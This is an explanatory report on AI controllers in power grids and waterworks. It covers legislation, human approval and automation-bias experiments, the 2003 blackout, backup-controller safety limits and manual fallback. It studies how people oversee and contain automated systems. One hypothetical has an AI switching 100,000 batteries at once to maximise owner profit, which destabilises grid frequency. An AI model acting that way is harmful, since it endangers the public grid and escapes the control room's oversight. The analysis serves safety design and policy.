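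Grid operators have been more cautious. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which manages the flow of power on the state's high-voltage lines, has used machine learning mainly to inform people, as has ERCOT in Texas. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in July 2025 that CAISO had begun using machine learning in live operations to forecast demand, solar and wind output, and congestion. CAISO was also about to become the first grid operator in North America to use AI in managing outages, starting with a pilot to search outage reports, which staff had been reading themselves.

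The committee presented CAISO's use of AI as an example of what SB 833 addressed. But the bill would probably not have applied to CAISO, because its duties fell on state agencies and CAISO is a non-profit corporation.

K-water, South Korea's state water company, uses AI at its Hwaseong treatment works to set chemical doses and adjust other parts of the process. In 2023 the World Economic Forum credited the works with cutting chemical costs by 19% and electricity use by 10%. Chemical dosing is slow enough for a person to supervise and easy to limit with conventional equipment, so it is better suited to a learned controller than a protective relay's job is.

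The companies measured savings in electricity, steam and chemicals, not failures prevented, so these results do not settle whether a bar would lead to deaths. At best, the published results suggest that learned controllers operating within firm limits can save money without an obvious loss of reliability. Most of the results also come from companies with a product or reputation to promote, which are less likely to publicise a trial that went badly.

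### Moving a grid from outside the control room

All these systems had permission from whoever ran the equipment. A power grid is also affected by its customers, who can change how much electricity they use without the control room's permission.

On 10 July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused several brief voltage dips. Nearby data centres switched to backup supplies to protect their computers, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. NERC's review found that frequency and voltage both rose, and that operators had to bring the voltage down. Ordinary protective equipment caused the drop in demand without any order from the control room, and software that schedules computing work could cause a similar one.

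Companies are now building such software, for good reasons. In May 2025, at a time of high demand, a start-up called Emerald AI cut the electricity use of 256 AI chips in Phoenix by 25% for three hours by slowing some jobs and rescheduling others. On 29 July 2025, companies that manage home batteries in California discharged more than 100,000 of them together for two hours in a planned test. The consultancy Brattle put their average output at 535 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized power station.

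Suppose an AI system manages 100,000 such batteries, each able to charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts, and aims only to make money for their owners. In the afternoon, when power is cheap, it charges them all, adding 500 megawatts to demand. At six in the evening the price jumps, and it switches every battery to discharging. The grid loses 500 megawatts of demand and gains 500 megawatts of supply:

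change = 100,000 × (5 + 5) kilowatts = 1,000 megawatts

Suppose also that the grid has no connections to its neighbours, was balanced at 60 hertz, and responds with 500 megawatts for each tenth of a hertz. That is roughly what 15,000 megawatts of generators at 5% droop would provide. Before any slower control acts, frequency settles at about 60.2 hertz:

rise in frequency = (1,000 ÷ 500) × 0.1 = 0.2 hertz

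With no border flows and B at −500, the area control error is:

ACE = 0 − 10 × (−500) × 0.2 = 1,000 megawatts

Automatic generation control would then signal power stations to cut their output by 1,000 megawatts. If the extra supply lowered the price again and the AI responded by recharging the batteries, the grid would go from a surplus of power to a shortage.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the AI spread the same switch over ten minutes, supply and demand would shift by 100 megawatts a minute, or about 7 megawatts between signals sent every four seconds. Power stations could follow that much more easily, especially if the control room knew it was coming. An abrupt switch could be dangerous even if every battery worked properly and the AI did what its owner wanted.

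Market bids are a less direct form of influence. A battery company might offer to sell 100 megawatts at $80 per megawatt-hour. If the grid's dispatch program accepts the offer, it sends the battery a target. Tesla's Autobidder software, which combines machine learning with conventional optimisation, has made such offers for the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia. The AI affects which power stations run, but the operator's program selects which offers to accept, and the operator can anticipate what the battery will do. Bids can still cause trouble if, for example, an AI system sells all of a battery's energy at six o'clock and there is a shortage at eight.

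The rules on AI in infrastructure would mostly not cover the company with 100,000 batteries. Montana's act applies to AI that controls a critical facility, and this AI controls equipment in people's garages. SB 833 was limited to state agencies. SB 1011 would have covered a utility that ran the batteries itself, but not an independent company doing the same thing. In Europe the software would probably count as optimisation rather than a safety component, although its supplier could lose that exemption if a failure would endanger health and safety. South Korea's law is the most likely to apply, because it covers AI in energy supply that could significantly affect people's safety, whatever the AI's stated purpose.

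Existing electricity law covers parts of the problem. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees most American wholesale power markets, forbids market manipulation, but its rule targets fraud and would not apply to a program that switched too fast without fraud. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new customers that use 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the grid cut their demand in an emergency. It would cover a large data centre but not 100,000 houses, because each house uses far less than 75 megawatts.

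Britain has come closest to regulating this kind of control directly. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would extend the country's security rules for essential services to companies that can remotely control at least 300 megawatts of customers' electrical equipment. The battery company would be well over that threshold. It would have to secure its systems and report incidents, but it would not have to have a person approve what the AI does.

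The older nuclear rule on indirect effects is another possible model, since it covers equipment outside the controls that can still change a reactor's power. A grid version could require a company to get the control room's consent before shifting more than, say, 100 megawatts within a minute. The company could get consent in advance for a whole category of changes, so nobody would have to approve each battery's changes separately. The requirement would apply whether a neural network, a timer or a person with a spreadsheet made the change, because the effect on the grid is the same.

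## What human approval can achieve

A rule that requires a control room or an individual to approve a change works only as well as the person deciding. An operator can involve that person before, during or after the AI's action, and can also keep the means to take over from the AI entirely.

| | What it can prevent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Any harmful action that the reviewer recognises | The reviewer has too little time, or accepts proposals out of habit |
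| Live supervision | Damage that builds up slowly enough for someone to step in | The supervisor's attention fades, or the fault moves too fast |
| Periodic review | Repeats of a mistake, and a gradual decline in performance | The first harm has already happened |
| Return to manual control | A long outage after the AI fails or staff switch it off | Staff are out of practice, or the manual equipment doesn't work |

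*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes prior approval as the strongest and slowest form of human oversight, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when decisions arrive too quickly. The book recommends combining several forms according to the stakes. At a waterworks, an AI system might adjust pump speeds while a control-room operator watches, but need approval before it drains a tank for cleaning. A manager could check the plant's electricity use and pressure records every month.

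Each form also needs the right information. A supervisor must be able to tell a bad action from one that is only unusual, such as filling every tank at three in the morning before a heatwave. A monthly reviewer needs a record of what the AI did as well as what it predicted. CISA and its partners recommend that logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines. Otherwise, a reviewer may not know who or what changed a setpoint.

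### Seconds to respond, or days

On a power grid, engineers can calculate how long a person would have. When a large power station fails, the other generators keep spinning but give up some of their energy of motion to meet demand, so they slow down and the frequency falls. The inertia constant measures how well a grid resists this. It is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the system's full capacity. The initial fall is:

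fall per second = (lost power ÷ system capacity) × normal frequency ÷ (2 × inertia constant)

Suppose a 60-hertz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 5% of its capacity:

0.05 × 60 ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.375 hertz per second

If nothing responded and the fall continued at that rate, frequency would drop by 0.5 hertz in about 1.3 seconds, or about 0.7 seconds with half the inertia. Relays on much of the North American grid start to disconnect customers at 59.5 hertz, the level it would then have reached. In practice, governors begin to slow the fall almost at once, before a control-room operator could finish reading the alarm.

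Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in her 1983 paper on industrial automation, *Ironies of Automation*, that failures which develop within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought, they should not build the process. People can still approve the automatic response, but they have to do so beforehand, when they choose the settings.

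Human approval can catch mistakes in maintenance plans before they cause harm. Suppose two power lines connect a power station to a city. Each carries 300 megawatts and can safely carry 500. An AI system proposes taking one out of service next Thursday for repairs. An engineer can see that the other line would have to carry 600 megawatts, 100 more than its limit. She has several days to move the work to a weekend, when demand is lower, or to ask the power station to reduce its output. She can check the plan with ordinary software, without knowing how the AI chose Thursday.

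Prior approval is most useful where a person has time to judge a proposal and can check it without relying on the AI. Many control-room decisions, such as whether to connect a shunt reactor when voltage is unsteady, only partly meet these conditions. In those cases, the value of approval depends heavily on how carefully people check the proposal.

### Why supervisors miss errors

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave staff with the rest, along with the job of watching the machine. Watching gives them less practice at running the plant. Experienced process operators change a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct themselves. An operator who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again, and usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong.

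Taking over also requires a detailed sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that staff who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense. A supervisor who has to take over without warning doesn't have time to do this.

Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

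Bainbridge's most serious objection is that operators install a computer because it makes some decisions better or faster than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can judge whether the results look acceptable, but cannot follow every step in real time. Bainbridge suggested that where people must check the details, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if these are less efficient. The decision tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds trained to run a simulated grid would be easier to follow than the neural network it imitated.

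### Experiments with wrong advice

Psychologists have measured automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, in several experiments. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested it in a task much like control-room work. The researchers trained 88 engineering students for about four hours to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and find faults in it by hand. The students then worked with a computer aid that diagnosed each fault and offered to repair it. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them always to check its diagnosis against the readings.

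A diagnostic aid gave students 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, then a wrong one. Of the students who had never seen it fail, 20.4% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen it fail once, at the start of the session. The longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, though five of them had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five seemed not to have properly taken in what they saw. A log of which screens a reviewer opened would therefore be poor evidence that the reviewer had checked anything.

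Seeing the aid fail helped a great deal, which suggests training reviewers by showing them failures. However, the training may have to include the kind of failure they need to catch. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some of their 24 participants to alarms that failed to sound. Those participants became more careful about missing alarms but no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

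*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that between 21% and 75% of participants accepted the wrong diagnosis in two earlier studies of this kind. It also describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid only identified where the ice was, while another also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, both improved the pilots' performance when they were right and worsened it when they were wrong, but wrong recommendations did more harm. These results show that a person who receives bad advice may do worse than one who receives none, although legislators tend to treat advice as the safe alternative to control.

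Results from students in a laboratory may not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. With more automation, the crews understood the state of the plant better, and their performance did not show the expected drop when the automation failed. Other researchers have since questioned whether the experiment was large enough to detect such a drop, and whether it measured the crews' understanding properly. The crews were also carrying out procedures, which is a different task from judging a recommendation that might be wrong. Still, this experiment is the closest of these to a real control room, and its results are the most encouraging.

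The evidence on professionals who use AI comes mainly from medicine, and it is much less reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

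*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other half's after statistical adjustment. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The result is discouraging for the EU's approach of making overseers aware of automation bias.

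Explanations from the AI don't reliably help either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people choosing between two manoeuvres followed an automated aid's advice 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong. Making the aid's reasoning more visible did not significantly change how often they followed wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, adds that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check independently. Someone reviewing an AI's plan to restore power to a whole region after a blackout would not have the easy check that the engineer with the two power lines had.

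Even an imperfect reviewer prevents a lot of harm. Suppose an AI system makes a proposal every five minutes, or 288 a day, and one in every 1,000 is dangerous. That is about 105 dangerous proposals a year. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a fifth of them lets through about 21, and one who accepts half lets through more than 50. Both reviewers reduce the danger, but neither has it under control. The share that gets through may also rise as the AI improves. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) points out that highly accurate automation tends to increase automation bias, making people less likely to notice the remaining errors. The total could still fall if the AI's error rate dropped faster than the reviewers' error rate rose.

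Operators can make the reviewer's job easier by changing what the software shows. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared several kinds of AI support for pilots. Pilots given only a recommendation relied on it too heavily and were no faster than those whose software supported their own reasoning throughout the decision. Pilots given both decided more quickly and with less over-reliance.

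One grid operator already uses similar software, called GridOptions, which offers staff several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves them to choose one and carry it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as among the first AI tools of its kind in a control room. Staff have to compare the plans at least a little to choose one, which they would not have to do if they only clicked "accept".

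### The alarms that stopped in 2003

A supervisor also depends on equipment to show that something is wrong. At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working. The control-room screens did not show the failure, and the staff took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies telephoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw nothing on their own system to confirm it. They did not realise until about 3:42 that their alarms had failed. The regional body that should have provided a second check also had trouble, because an analyst had stopped its state estimator from running automatically to fix a problem and forgotten to turn the automatic runs back on.

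Another major line failed just before 4:06, and about seven minutes later some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The joint U.S.-Canadian task force that investigated concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed could have prevented the wider blackout.

Spain's grid operators ran out of time in the 2025 blackout. In the 2003 blackout in North America, FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour after the first line failed, which was enough time to decide what to do, but they didn't know a decision was needed. A law requiring a person to be in charge would not have changed either outcome, because people were already in charge.

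Bainbridge had asked twenty years earlier who would notice when an alarm system was not working properly. One inexpensive answer is a separate device that receives a signal from the alarm software every few seconds and sounds a buzzer if the signal stops. The question is harder when AI selects which alarms to show, because software that is running normally may still hide the one that matters. CISA and its partners also warn that AI can raise false alarms that distract staff and lead to further mistakes.

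### SB 1011's tests for reviewers

California came close to writing some of these lessons into law. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011 (McNerney)* (2026) sets out four tests that a utility's reviewers would have had to meet under the April version of the bill:

- They have expertise in the part of the operation that the AI affects.
- They have enough information, time and access to data to evaluate its output.
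- They can reject, change or postpone what it proposes without suffering for it.
- No workflow, performance target or operational pressure makes rejection "functionally impractical".

The tests address the objection that human approval becomes a formality, and they would have prevented some of the ways a company can make it one. A utility could not have assigned approvals to a clerk or paid a bonus for approvals per hour. It would have had trouble defending a screen on which accepting a proposal takes one click and rejecting it requires a two-page form. The time requirement could have been especially effective. If each of 288 daily proposals took three minutes to evaluate, the utility would need 14.4 hours of a reviewer's undivided attention a day, and a regulator could check whether it had the staff.

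But a reviewer can meet all four tests and still miss the error. The most experienced radiologists had expertise, yet when the AI was wrong, more than half of their ratings were too. The five students who looked at every relevant reading had the information, and nobody would have punished them for rejecting the diagnosis. The tests protect against pressure from an employer much better than against a reviewer's fading attention.

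A fifth test could measure results. An operator would give reviewers practice proposals, some dangerous, and count how many of the dangerous ones they caught. If a reviewer caught all of 20 dangerous proposals, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the reviewer probably misses fewer than about 15% of similar ones. That limit is loose, but it is more than any of the other four tests would reveal. The practice should take place on a simulator. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to a working system, because staff would stop trusting it.

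The Senate Appropriations Committee deleted the four tests in May, before the bill stalled, and weakened a related requirement. The April text required utilities to show in their workforce plans that understaffing would not make review "nominal". According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1011 (McNerney)* (2026), utilities would instead have had to maintain enough staff for "meaningful" review, with the utilities commission setting the number. The commission could have restored all four tests in its own standards or left them all out.

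### Safe limits with a backup controller

Engineers have another way to contain a system they cannot fully predict, and it does not depend on anyone's attention. They let the learned controller act freely within safe limits and have a much simpler controller take over at those limits. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a version of this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. Engineers now often call the general approach run-time assurance.

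Suppose the waterworks wants an AI system to decide when to fill a storage tank that holds 1,000 cubic metres. The engineers would proceed as follows:

1. They set the hard limit. The fire service needs a reserve, so the tank must never hold less than 300 cubic metres.
2. They design a backup that they can check completely. In this case it is one rule in a conventional controller, which starts a separate pump and keeps it running. The pump delivers 250 cubic metres an hour and takes 15 minutes to start.
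3. They work out when the backup must take over. If the town never uses more than 200 cubic metres an hour, the tank can lose 50 while the pump starts. A monitor checks the level every five minutes, during which the tank can lose another 17. The gauge may be wrong by 20. The boundary is therefore 300 + 50 + 17 + 20 = 387, which they round up to 390.
4. They let the AI run the ordinary pumps as it likes while the level is above 390.
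5. If the monitor reads 390 or less, it blocks the AI's commands and starts the backup. The AI gets control back only when the tank has refilled to, say, 500, so that control does not switch back and forth.

A similar calculation would prevent the tank from overflowing. This approach is attractive because nobody has to prove anything about the AI. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the assumptions behind the boundary, and a person can approve all of these in advance without hurrying.

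The best evidence comes from aviation. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes control, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The unpredictable controller here is a human, but the design is the same. Google's cooling system, whose local controls check every action the AI chooses, is a partial example from infrastructure.

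The fixed-rule checks in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated chemical plant had mixed results, but they judged proposals one by one and came with no proof that a backup could always recover. A list of sensible-looking checks protects much less well than a boundary that engineers have calculated.

The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. If a main bursts and the tank loses 600 cubic metres an hour, the backup pump cannot keep up and the boundary is in the wrong place. If the monitor and the AI share a faulty gauge, or an intruder can alter its readings, the backup may never start. The AI can also do damage without crossing the boundary, for example by switching the ordinary pumps on and off until they wear out, so the engineers need to limit how often and how fast it acts.

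The most important limitation is that the design needs a safe state to return to. A tank has one because the pump can fill it, but a large power grid does not, and keeping its voltage under control depends on thousands of machines owned by different companies. Engineers could set firm limits for one battery or substation much more easily than for an AI that ran the whole grid. Even local limits can interact badly. In a heatwave, the backups at 100 waterworks might each start a 2-megawatt pump within the same few minutes, adding 200 megawatts to demand when the grid had the least spare capacity.

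Wide margins also make the AI less useful. If the engineers allowed for burst mains, they might have to set the boundary at 800 cubic metres, leaving the AI little room to save electricity. An operator would then have to decide whether the AI was worth installing.

### Keeping the ability to run by hand

The backup controller may fail too, and there will be some problems it can't handle. Staff then have to run the plant themselves, and they may be less prepared to do so the more capable the automation has been. Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no help with simulated faults or one of three aids that did progressively more of the work. All the aids improved performance while they were working. When the students had to return to manual control, the problems appeared among those who had used the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they confirmed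 its diagnosis.

The loss of manual skill can be hard to see at first. Bainbridge described a concern that early automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned by running the same plants by hand, and that their successors would never have had that practice. If a waterworks installs an AI controller in 2027, its staff may be able to take over very well for ten years, but poorly after the older operators retire.

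Her preferred remedy was for staff to control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. If that is impractical, they need a simulator. A crude one is enough to teach how the plant generally behaves, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. Since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general problem-solving, not set responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

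Practised staff also need equipment that works without the AI, such as valves with working handwheels and pumps with switches beside them. They need to see what the plant is doing too, so Bainbridge endorsed a proposal to wire the displays for the main readings directly to the instruments. If the AI's software also draws the control-room screens, switching it off could leave staff with the controls but no readings.

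In December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. Because the intruders had also disabled some of the remote-control equipment, the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months. They could do this because the breakers still had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them.

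Many utilities would struggle to find enough staff. Suppose a water company has 40 remote pumping stations and four employees on duty. Each employee would have to start the pumps at ten stations. At 45 minutes per station, including the drive, the last pumps would start after seven and a half hours. If the town's tanks hold six hours of water, some districts will run dry even though all the pumps work and all four employees are available.

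If the AI first hands over to conventional automatic control, that system can hold the pumps at safe settings while people travel to the site and work out what has gone wrong. An operator can test the whole arrangement by switching the AI off for a shift when demand is low. The shift will probably use more electricity than usual, and someone may make a mistake, but staff will be there to correct it and the tanks will be full.
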